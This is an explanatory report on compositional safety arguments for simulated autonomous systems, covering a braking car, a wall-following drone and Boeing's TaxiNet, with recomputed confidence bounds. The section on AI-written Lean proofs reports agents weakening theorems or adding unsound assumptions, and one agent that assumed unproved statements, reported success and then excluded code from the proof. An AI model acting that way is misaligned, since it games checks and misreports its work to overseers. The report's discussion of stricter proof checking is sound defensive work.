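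Under the manufacturer guarantees, the radar is within 0.1 metres of the truth if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate in two of the simulator's weather settings. When both conditions hold, those two accurate readings make the whole perception system accurate, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this step in Lean.

When either condition fails, the median's error depends on the camera. If the simulated sensors behave as described, the radar errs upwards and the laser downwards, so the two are never wrong in the same direction. The median can therefore be more than 0.1 metres too high only if the radar and camera both are at the same time step, and more than 0.1 metres too low only if the laser and camera both are. In both cases the median's error is no larger than the camera's, which is usually small.

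The formula for the filter in the appendix contains what is probably a misprint. The median of three readings is

$$\min\big(\max(d_1,d_2),\ \max(d_1,d_3),\ \max(d_2,d_3)\big),$$

but the printed version has the first pair twice and leaves out the pair $d_1, d_3$. With readings of 30, 80 and 30, it would return 80. Lean checks a proof of whatever formula it receives, so a person still has to read the formula and confirm that it describes a median.

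### From the reading to the brakes

An ordinary feedback controller sets the throttle, and a safety filter can override it. If the distance reading is at or below a buffer distance plus 0.1 metres, the filter commands full braking. The extra 0.1 metres allows for the largest error the perception contract permits. Vin and colleagues proved the filter's contract without having to prove anything about the feedback controller, because the filter acts after it.

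Under the remaining contracts, the speedometer is exact, and a full-braking command lowers the car's speed by 0.9 at each time step until the car stops. The braking contract is assumed to hold with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, on the grounds that outside testing could establish such a figure.

| Contract | Guarantee | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed, 100% |
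| Laser | Within 0.1 m in two weather settings | Assumed, 100% |
| Median filter | Outputs the middle reading | Proved |
| Perception in all other conditions | Within 0.1 m at every time step | Tested in simulation |
| Speedometer | Exact speed | Assumed, 100% |
| Safety filter | Full braking if the reading is at or below the buffer plus 0.1 m | Proved |
| Actuator | Full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 per time step until the car stops | Assumed, 99% |

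A refinement step, which Vin and colleagues proved by hand in Lean, derives the 5-metre claim from these contracts.

### Where the claim applies

The contract for the whole car has assumptions of its own:

- The car is always in a lane.
- Both cars' speeds stay between 0 and 5.4.
- In one time step, neither car's speed falls by more than 0.9 or rises by more than 0.5.
- The car starts from rest, with a gap larger than the buffer distance.
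- At each time step, the gap changes by exactly the relative speed of the two cars.

The appendix gives no units for speed. If they are metres per second, the limit is about 19 km/h, typical of a traffic jam. The last assumption excludes a third car cutting in, which would shrink the gap suddenly. The limit on deceleration excludes a car ahead that stops abruptly because it has hit something.

The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). That is about five times the speed in the example, so a car that brakes equally hard needs about 26 times the distance to stop. Manufacturers call the requirement unrealistic, and in November 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September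 2031, as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026) reports.

As with any contract, runs that break one of these assumptions count as successes. The appendix lists zero assumption violations among the tested runs, but this count is for the perception contract, which has no assumptions in the version without guarantees. The count therefore does not show how often the five conditions above hold. If they held in only half of the runs, a bound of 94.59% over all runs would mean a success rate of at least 89.18% in that half. These percentages apply only to simulated driving.

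### Rebuilding the two totals

Without the guarantees, the perception contract has to be tested in all conditions. Of the 4,153 scenes that ScenicProver drew, it rejected 559 and left them out of the pass rate. The remaining 3,594 runs produced 3,374 passes and 220 failures, a pass rate of 93.88%. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns this into a lower bound of 92.55% at 99.9% confidence. Combining it with the actuator's 99% by the union bound gives

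$$92.55\% + 99\% - 100\% = 91.55\% .$$

The combined confidence is 99.8%.

With the guarantees, weak merge lets ScenicProver count a scene as a pass without simulating it if the car ahead is wide enough and the weather is good. Vin and colleagues put the share of such scenes at 35%, and it was 34% in the eight-hour test.

| | Without guarantees | With guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
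| Scenes passed without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Total passes | 3,374 | 5,322 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Pass rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

### What longer tests can add

More runs bring the lower bound for perception closer to the true pass rate but cannot keep it above that rate. If the observed rates are close to the true ones, the whole-car bound can rise to about 92.9% without the guarantees and about 95.4% with them. Halving the distance between the bound and the pass rate takes about four times as many runs. Another 24 hours of simulation would raise the 94.59% bound by roughly 0.4 percentage points.

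The actuator's assumed 99% sets another limit: even if perception never failed, the total could not exceed 99%.

In the paper, the version with guarantees had a bound of 93.27% after 15 minutes, higher than the other version reached in eight hours.

| Minutes of testing | Without guarantees | With guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 5 | 77.17% | 87.59% |
| 15 | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 30 | 87.08% | 93.17% |
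| 60 | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 480 | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The bound with guarantees then fell slightly over the next 45 minutes, which suggests that the first 15 minutes were lucky. At the full test's average pace, 15 minutes cover about 170 scenes, and the final failure rate of 3.6% would produce about six failures among them. A bound as high as 93.27% is possible only with two failures or fewer. Six would have given a whole-car bound of about 89%, below the eight-hour result without guarantees. The 15-minute figure is still a valid bound at its stated confidence, but someone who repeated the experiment would probably not match it so soon.

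### If the sensor guarantees are slightly wrong

The argument assumes that both sensor guarantees hold in every run. If each held in only 99% of runs, failures could rise by up to two percentage points, by the union bound. The perception bound would fall from 95.59% to 93.59%, and the whole-car bound from 94.59% to 92.59%. The advantage over the version without guarantees would shrink from 3.04 points to 1.04, and it would disappear if each guarantee held in only about 98.5% of runs.

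The loss is smaller if the 1% refers only to scenes in which both guarantees apply. These make up 34% of all scenes, so the two guarantees add at most 0.68 percentage points of failures, and the whole-car bound is 93.91%. A manufacturer that states "99% accurate" on a data sheet would have to specify which runs the percentage refers to.

An engineer would also have to make this correction separately. ScenicProver's method of skipping scenes works only when the contract for those scenes is certain. If its probability is any lower, the procedure returns zero passes.

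The counts in the appendix give reason to think that the guarantees fail in the simulation. Both versions test the same perception contract on scenes from the same Scenic program. If the guarantees held, every scene they cover would pass, whether simulated or skipped, so the two pass rates should agree apart from chance. The only benefit of skipping scenes would be a larger sample. With the pass rate unchanged at 93.88%, the larger sample would have raised the perception bound from 92.55% to about 92.8%. The bound rose to 95.59% because the pass rate was also 2.55 points higher.

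That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the perception contract held in 95.59% of runs, the probability of seeing 220 or more failures in 3,594 runs would be about one in a million. For the test without guarantees, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 95.05% at 99.9% confidence. This is below the lower bound of 95.59% from the other test, so the two bounds cannot both hold for the same contract and distribution.

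The counts also allow a rough estimate of where the missing failures are. In the test without guarantees, 6.12% of all runs failed. Scenes outside the guarantees are 66% of the total and failed at a rate of 5.41%, so they account for 3.57 percentage points. The other 2.55 points must come from the scenes that the guarantees cover, so about 7.5% of those scenes failed, although the guarantees imply that none should.

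One possible cause is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes fails in conditions where its contract requires accuracy. The radar is more likely to fail when the car ahead is smaller, but its chance of failure could still be above zero for a car 1.8 metres wide. The two tests may also have differed in a way the appendix does not show, although both list the same program with the same identifying code. If the guarantees are false in the simulation, the 94.59% is unjustified, but the 91.55% is unaffected because it does not use them.

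This check was possible only because Vin and colleagues ran both versions and published the counts. An engineer who relied on a guarantee from the start would not simulate the scenes it covers, and so would never see the failures in them. Simulating a few hundred of these scenes anyway, as a precaution, would take little extra work. At a failure rate of 7.5%, 100 such scenes would almost certainly contain at least one failure.

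### What a whole-car test would measure

The version of the argument without guarantees is already compositional, but it uses less information. It counts how often the perception system breaks its contract, then combines the result with the actuator's assumed 99% and the proofs. A whole-system test would record a failure whenever the gap to the car ahead fell to 5 metres or less while the top-level assumptions held, but neither version of the argument counts these failures.

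Such a test could give a much higher bound, because a perception error above 0.1 metres is often harmless. If the car ahead is 40 metres away and the reading is 40.2, the perception contract fails for the entire run, although the car does not need to brake. A reading that is too low only makes the car brake early, and while one that is too high can delay braking, the next reading may correct it a moment later. The proof also allows for the worst combination of speeds and braking that the assumptions permit, so most runs have room to spare.

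The refinement proof limits how badly the whole-car test could turn out. It shows that, with an exact speedometer, the gap cannot fall to 5 metres unless the perception contract or the actuator contract fails. If the simulated brakes always work as specified, at most 220 of the 3,594 runs can therefore end with the cars too close. The following table gives the bound that a whole-car test would produce at 99.8% confidence, for three possible outcomes:

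| Runs in which the car came too close | Lower bound from a whole-car test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 22 (a tenth of the perception failures) | 98.9% |
| 220 (all of the perception failures) | 92.6% |

Even in the worst case, the whole-car test's result is better than 91.55%. It would be worse than the 94.59% from the version with guarantees only if the car came too close in more than about 155 runs, or 70% of the perception failures. That seems unlikely if the simulated sensors behave as described, because the median's error then never exceeds the camera's small random noise. Vin and colleagues showed that sensor guarantees can improve a compositional bound if the guarantees are true, but their figures do not show that the improved bound is better than a whole-car test.

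The comparison is less one-sided if the 99% for the actuator describes real brakes that sometimes underperform, while the simulated brakes never do. A whole-car simulation then provides no evidence about brake failures, so the engineer has to subtract the actuator's 1 percentage point from its result too. The three bounds become 98.83%, 97.9% and 91.6%. The first two are still well above 94.59%.

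Dropping the lower limit from the perception contract would recover some of what the compositional argument loses. For the 5-metre claim, only readings that are too high are dangerous. If the true gap is at or below the buffer distance and the reading is no more than 0.1 metres too high, the safety filter commands full braking, which is all the rest of the argument requires. Runs in which the laser and the camera both read too low would then pass, and engineers could check the same recorded traces against the weaker contract without further simulation.

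In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues go further and derive the permitted errors from the safety claim. Their contracts allow any error in the estimated state as long as the controller's response to that estimate preserves an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step, such as "the gap is long enough to stop in". Such a contract could permit an error of several metres when the car ahead is far away but very little when it is close. Their algorithms construct the contracts from a finite set of images, so engineers would still need to test how often a contract holds on new images.

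A Caltech thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, also argues, in discussing metrics for object detectors, that perception errors usually differ in how much they endanger the whole system. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector mistakes each kind of object for each other kind, to calculate the probability that the system meets its safety requirement. With this method, a frequent but harmless confusion need not lower that probability as much as a rare and dangerous one.

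Weaker contracts are a problem if the car must do more than keep its distance, because a car that brakes for no reason or never moves still satisfies the 5-metre claim. Truck drivers have complained of automatic brakes triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, in some cases bringing the truck to a complete stop in its lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026). The lower limit on the distance reading restrains this kind of needless braking, so engineers who drop it from the safety argument would need a separate contract, with its own evidence, to limit false alarms.

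## A drone flying along a wall: comparison with whole-system tests

Neither version of the argument in the braking example tested the safety claim directly, so the published figures cannot be used to judge whether composition beats whole-system testing. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Vin and colleagues added a second example that includes a whole-system test. A simulated quadrotor drone flies along a wall in wind and must keep its distance from the wall and the ground. After eight hours of simulation, the whole-system test gave a lower bound of 99.61% and the compositional argument gave 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence.

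### The drone and its claim

The drone has two estimates of its position, one from satellite positioning and one from visual-inertial odometry, which tracks ground features with a camera and combines them with motion-sensor readings. As in the braking example, simple models produce both estimates by adding errors to the true position, and no neural network runs.

The satellite error is small when reception is good, but when reception is poor an occasional reading can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres. Strong wind tilts the drone, so the odometry loses track of the ground features and its errors become larger and more frequent. Wind also makes the drone follow its commands less accurately.

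Software converts both positions into distances to the wall and the ground. For each surface, a median filter then combines the two new readings with its own previous output. For example, if the drone is 4 metres from the wall, the previous output was 4.05, the odometry reads 4.1 and a bad satellite reading gives 5.5, the filter outputs 4.1. The filter only works for isolated errors. If the satellite reading stays 1.5 metres too high while the drone approaches the wall, the output hardly changes until its error has also grown to 1.5 metres.

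The claim has a safety part and a progress part. The drone must never come within 1 metre of the wall or the ground, and whenever it is far enough from either surface, it must move closer to that surface. A drone that hovers in open air therefore fails to meet the claim, unlike a stationary car in the braking example.

### What the proof covers

The proof applies to scenes with good satellite reception, horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second, crosswind of at most 5 and vertical wind of at most 2. In these conditions, Vin and colleagues assume that both sensors measure distance to within 0.3 metres, as a manufacturer might specify. They also assume a limit on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands. Engineers could establish this limit in a wind tunnel. As with the car's sensors, the median is accurate if two readings are, so the fused distance is also within 0.3 metres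 of the truth.

The controller's contract limits the approach speed to 1 metre per second for each metre by which the measured distance exceeds 3.2 metres, up to a maximum of 2 metres per second towards the wall. The limit reaches that maximum at a reading of 5.2 metres. A reading can be 0.3 metres too low, so the limit is certain to be at its maximum only when the true distance is at least 5.5 metres, which is where the progress requirement for the wall begins. The same calculation for the ground, where the maximum is 1.5 metres per second, gives 5 metres.

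The assumed contracts and the proofs about the filter and controllers imply the full claim in 53% of scenes. For the other 47%, ScenicProver simulates the complete drone and checks the claim directly. A weak merge joins the two parts.

### Results after eight hours

| | Whole-system test | Compositional argument |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes passed without simulation | 0 | 1,980 |
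| Total passes | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Highest failure rate still possible | 1 in 254 | 1 in 539 |

After four hours the compositional bound was already 99.64%, higher than the whole-system test reached in eight.

This comparison is fairer than the one in the braking example because both columns count passes and failures of the same claim. No component has its own tested contract, so overly strict component contracts do not weaken the compositional argument. The argument also has only one tested figure, so there are no failure probabilities to add and the confidence stays at 99.9%. Every simulated run met the claim's starting condition of being at least 5.5 metres from the wall and 5 metres from the ground, so no run passed merely because the claim did not apply.

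### Why the proof doubles the number of runs

Suppose a tester has time for $m$ simulations and a proof covers a fraction $q$ of scenes. Only the remaining $1-q$ need simulation, so the tester can draw $N$ scenes, where

$$N(1-q) = m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{m}{1-q}.$$

The same budget is therefore equivalent to $1/(1-q)$ times as many runs, or about 2.1 times as many here, where $q$ is 0.53. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure probability shrinks by the same factor.

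The general formula for weak merge gives the same result. The 1,738 simulated runs on their own give a bound of 99.60% for the scenes outside the proof. With 100% for the 53.25% of drawn scenes that the proof covers, the merged bound is

$$0.5325 \times 100\% + 0.4675 \times 99.60\% = 99.81\% .$$

The gain grows slowly at first and then steeply:

| Share of scenes covered by proof | Runs counted per simulated run |
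|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 |
| 53% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A tenfold gain requires a proof that covers 90% of scenes, and the remaining 10% are likely to include those with the worst weather and sensor readings.

The doubling also depends on the assumption that three contracts, two for the sensors and one for the drone's response to commands, hold 100% of the time. If the drone failed in 0.39% of the scenes that the proof is supposed to cover, the compositional bound would fall to 99.61% and the advantage would disappear. Split equally among the three contracts, that is a failure rate of about 0.13% each, or one scene in 770.

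Unlike the published counts in the braking example, the drone's counts give no reason to doubt the sensor guarantees. Roughly 930 of the 1,752 whole-system runs must have fallen in the covered conditions, and none failed. At 99.9% confidence, however, 930 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.74%, nearly twice the rate that would cancel the advantage. The runs also test the sensor guarantees only indirectly, because a sensor error of 0.4 metres violates the sensor's contract but would rarely bring the drone within a metre of the wall.

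### A one-in-a-million claim

Each simulation took about 16.5 seconds. To show with 99.9% confidence that the drone fails less than once in a million runs, the whole-system test needs 6.9 million runs without a failure, or about 3.6 years of continuous simulation. With the proof, the simulation would take about 1.7 years. Running a hundred simulations in parallel would reduce these times to 13 days and 6 days, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

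The assumed contracts are a bigger problem. At this level, they would use up the whole allowance if they failed in one flight in a million, so they must fail less often than that. Showing by tests that even one of them does so would take 6.9 million failure-free trials with real sensors or in a real wind tunnel. The proof therefore halves the simulation time but moves much of the burden to hardware tests that nobody has run.

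### Proofs written by an AI agent

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking example entirely by hand, which took significant time. For the drone example, which they describe as similarly complex, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes.

Other projects report similar savings. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, gave a language model five control problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software with continuous physics, could solve none of them automatically. When the model proposed proof steps and KeYmaera X checked them, all five proofs succeeded. The cooling proof had taken a human expert three days. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write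 and verify security software, and estimates from a single comparison that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand.

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents tend to weaken the theorem they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that makes the proof compile. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the statements it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

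ScenicProver closes the most obvious of these loopholes by generating the theorem statements from the contracts, so the agent supplies only the proof, which Lean checks. Smaller loopholes remain. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends stricter checks for them. One is to list the axioms a proof relies on, which exposes any the agent has added. The strictest is to build the proof in isolation and compare the proved statement with a trusted copy. ScenicProver checks proofs through Lean's REPL, an interface for submitting code to Lean. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a dedicated checker as safer because it guards against added axioms and tampering with Lean's environment. Nothing suggests that the drone proofs exploit such a weakness, and running a stricter checker on them would take little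 effort.

Even a perfect check shows only that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. In the drone example, the software computes the distance to the wall by subtracting the drone's sideways position from 10 metres, the wall's position in the simulation. Neither sensor measures the wall itself. If a real wall stood at 9 metres, the proofs would still be valid, but every computed distance would be a metre too long.

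The rated conditions have a similar weakness, since a flight may start in them and then leave them. ScenicProver can skip a scene because reception and wind are parameters of the starting scene. In a real flight, reception may get worse as the drone approaches the wall, which can block or reflect satellite signals, and wind comes in gusts.

In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof obligation still passed, because none of them concerned the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged data with an independent implementation. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes 105 million automated tests of a compression library that agents had written and verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find a memory error in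 the Lean runtime, the software on which all Lean programs run, and a crash in a part of the library that had no proofs.

As agents take over the proofs, more of the work left to people is writing specifications. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents repaired faults in real software. Asking them to write their own specification and verify the repair against it did not help, but giving them a correct one raised the success rate from 85% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the verification tool. For the drone, writing the specification means deciding what the sensors guarantee, what counts as progress and which winds to include.

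Proofs that take little work could still increase the share of scenes covered. If the odometry meets its specification, the fused distance should be at most 1.5 metres too high in scenes with poor reception and light wind. The controller stops approaching at a reading of 3.2 metres, when the drone is at least 1.7 metres away, which leaves 0.7 metres for wind and delayed responses. If that is enough, an agent might prove the safety part of the claim for these scenes too. The progress part would need a separate argument, and a manufacturer would have to guarantee the 1.5-metre limit.

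### What a change does to the evidence

Besides better bounds, Vin and colleagues expect composition to make updates less work, because only the changed components need new tests or proofs. The drone example lacks this advantage. Its tested contract covers the complete drone outside the rated conditions, so a new filter, controller or sensor could change the result of any of the 1,738 simulated runs. After a change to the controller, an agent might renew the controller's proof in minutes, and the other component proofs would remain valid, but all the simulations would have to be rerun. The proof would still halve the number of simulations needed for a given bound.

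In the braking example, the test evidence for perception may not hold with a new brake controller, even though perception has its own contract. The tests measured how often perception meets that contract in runs that the old controller produced. The contract requires an accurate reading at every time step when the car is behind another, so a controller that follows other cars for longer gives the sensors more chances to fail. The dependence on the controller would be stronger with a real camera, because distance, motion blur and the dipping of the car's nose under braking all affect the image.

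*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) described a form of this problem in aviation, where regulators certified aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software components separately. Rushby proposed assume-guarantee reasoning as a remedy. This works directly for a proved contract, but a contract that holds in 99% of runs needs a further argument that it will still hold at that rate after the change.

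### Arguments for reusing old tests

The simplest argument is that the change had no effect on the recorded runs. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) gives a condition under which this holds when engineers add a skill, such as a recovery manoeuvre, to a controller. If the skill cannot influence anything before it activates, and its activation condition is false at every state of a recorded run, the new controller reproduces that run exactly. The result requires deterministic simulation, so a simulator with random gusts would have to replay the same gusts.

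Suppose engineers add an emergency climb to the drone, and its trigger occurs in 50 of the 1,738 simulated runs. They could keep the other 1,688 and repeat only those 50, which takes about 14 minutes instead of eight hours. This is a fair test only if they didn't design the climb by studying those same runs. Retraining a network usually changes its output slightly at every time step, so they would have to repeat all the runs.

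For a controller that changes everywhere, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) reweights runs recorded with the old controller. Suppose that in some situation the old controller brakes with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.75. A run in which the old controller braked there gets a weight of 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and a run in which it did not gets 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A run's overall weight is the product of its weights from all time steps. The weighted average of any measure of harm over the old runs estimates the harm that the new controller would cause. Tangri and Calliess turn this estimate into an upper bound with a stated confidence before the new controller has acted. Their runs come from the real system, so the accuracy of the simulator does not affect the guarantee.

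The method needs three things:

- Engineers must know the probability with which each controller chooses each action.
- The old controller must sometimes take every action that the new one might take.
- The product of the weights must stay below a known limit.

ScenicProver's components are deterministic, so they fail the second condition whenever the two controllers disagree. Engineers would have to add some randomness to the old controller while recording. The third condition is hard to meet in long runs because the ratios multiply across time steps. A ratio of only 1.05 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 131, and a higher limit on the weights generally means the test needs more data.

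Repeated updates also lower the overall confidence. If engineers certify a new version every month for ten years, each time at 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one of the 120 bounds is wrong could be as high as 12%, by the union bound. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by fixing a total allowance for error and giving each update a smaller share of it than the last, starting with a half, a sixth and a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow.

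Testers can preserve and reweight recorded runs of the complete system, so these techniques help whole-system testing as much as they help composition. This weakens the argument that any change forces a whole-system tester to start again.

Another option is to rely on a judgement that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident in advance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season. The method takes the worst case over all the prior beliefs that fit these figures.

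The old evidence adds little, since 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds almost nothing. This confidence is a degree of belief about one particular car, so engineers can't enter it directly into ScenicProver's formulas, where confidence describes how often a method is right. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car fixed and leave software updates to future work. For a retrained network, the assessor would also need reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is much of what the new tests were meant to show.

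## An aircraft steered by camera on a taxiway

The braking and drone examples used simple formulas in place of sensors, so neither contained a trained network. This example uses TaxiNet, a trained network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes a colour image from a camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers using these two estimates, and the camera takes its next picture from the aircraft's new position. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line, which puts it off the taxiway, or if its heading is more than 35 degrees away from the line's direction.

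In 2018 Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed contracts for networks in autonomous systems, based on analysis of the network itself. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal left open how the contracts relate to the safety of the whole system. For example, a proof that small changes to an image leave the estimate unchanged does not show that the estimate is right. The group published two ways to avoid this problem that year, one that assigns probabilities to the network's errors and one that assumes the worst case.

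### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a probabilistic model that divides the taxiway into parallel strips and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries about 11.7 degrees either side of the centerline. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions. For each true heading category, they counted how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each of the three categories.

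| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet is much better at recognising left headings than right ones, possibly because of the camera's position. Its average error is about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, according to Păsăreanu's slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

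A similar table covers the distance from the line. The two tables form a perception abstraction, which replaces the camera, the network and the scenery with a probability for each possible reading in each true state. Its size depends on the number of strips and headings, not on the size of the network. The group treated errors in distance and heading as independent to keep the model simple.

The next step joins the tables to the controller and the aircraft's motion. Let $\alpha(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the network reads state $s$ as $y$, let $g(y)$ be the controller's command for that reading, and let $f(s,u)$ be the state that follows when the aircraft carries out command $u$ in state $s$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

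$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y))=s'} \alpha(y \mid s).$$

The sum includes all the readings that lead to $s'$, even wrong ones that happen to produce the right command. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a failure state, without sampling runs. This took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30.

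### A three-state example

Suppose an aircraft can be at the centre of the taxiway, at its edge or off it. At the centre, the camera system wrongly reads "edge" 10% of the time, and the needless correction takes the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, the system correctly reads "edge" 80% of the time, and the aircraft steers back. The other 20% of the time, the system reads "centre", and the aircraft holds its course and leaves the taxiway.

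| After | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 move | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 moves | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 moves | 87.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |

Each row follows from the one above. After two moves, for example, the aircraft has an 89% chance of being at the centre (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) and a 2% chance of being off the taxiway (0.1 × 0.2).

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 70% of the test images. At that rate, a contract requiring 30 correct estimates in a row would hold in about 1 run in 44,000. In the chain, errors count only if they take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

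The table also stays valid after some changes that invalidate other test evidence. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state, but not the probability of each reading in a given state. Engineers can therefore put a new controller into the chain and keep the old table. This works only if the images within each strip stay similar, since a controller that keeps the aircraft to one side of a strip changes the camera's view.

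### Failure probabilities and the run-time guard

The paper plots the failure probabilities as curves and prints no values. Multiplying out its model by hand for three moves, from the centre line with a straight heading, gives these figures:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard is a set of rules about the values of neurons inside TaxiNet. The group extracted these rules by looking for patterns that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule combines eight conditions on individual neurons. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system rejects it and takes another. After a set number of consecutive rejections, it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82%), and the group built new tables from those alone. TaxiNet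 is more accurate on the accepted images, so the failure probabilities fall by about half.

Even with the guard, the aircraft would fail about once in 80 such stretches, which is far short of any aviation standard. The system was at an early stage, and Boeing cared more about trends than exact values. Boeing began retraining the network in response to the tables.

### Confidence intervals on the table

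Each percentage in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images. The group used FACT, a tool that replaces the percentages with unknown parameters and finds the range of failure probabilities consistent with the counts at a chosen confidence level.

In the three-state example, suppose the 10% and 20% error rates were each estimated from 1,000 images. At 99% confidence for each, the true error rate lies between about 7.7% and 12.7% at the centre and between 16.8% and 23.5% at the edge. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends puts the risk after two moves between 1.3% and 3.0%. By the union bound, both intervals contain the true rates with 98% confidence.

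At a horizon of 4, the intervals for TaxiNet lie below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. FACT could not analyze a longer horizon within two hours. The analysis leaves out any misreading that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading read as right. That misreading could still occur at a rate of up to 0.22%, at 99% confidence, given zero cases in 2,101 images. It is dangerous because the controller would turn the aircraft further left, but it would add little to the total probability of failure here, since the aircraft seldom heads left.

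Later work uses similar measurements while the aircraft is moving. Scarbro and Mangal block actions that are unsafe for error rates within such intervals. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of possible positions from conformal prediction to decide which actions to block.

### Assuming the worst about the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues ask instead which readings the aircraft can tolerate. They leave the network out, let the readings take any value, and compute the weakest assumption on perception that keeps the aircraft safe. Any network that satisfies this assumption is safe in the model, and any network that violates it can cause a failure. The method has four steps:

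1. Check that the controller never causes a failure when every reading is correct.
2. Let the readings take any value, and trace backwards from each failure to the last reading that could have prevented it.
3. Merge situations that the available information cannot tell apart, and treat a sequence of readings as unsafe if any of the merged situations ends in failure.
4. Remove the unsafe sequences. Those that remain make up the assumption.

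Three strips and three headings give nine possible readings. If the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and heading right, three readings are acceptable: right strip heading right, right strip heading straight, and centre strip heading right. All three make the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract rules like this as requirements for testing and training the network, and Boeing used them to help write its own requirements. Like the perception contracts in the braking discussion, these rules don't require perfect accuracy.

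Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft at the first unsafe reading. A monitor has no access to the true position, so they also computed a version that refers only to the sequence of readings. This version has seven states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99. With 101 strips, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds.

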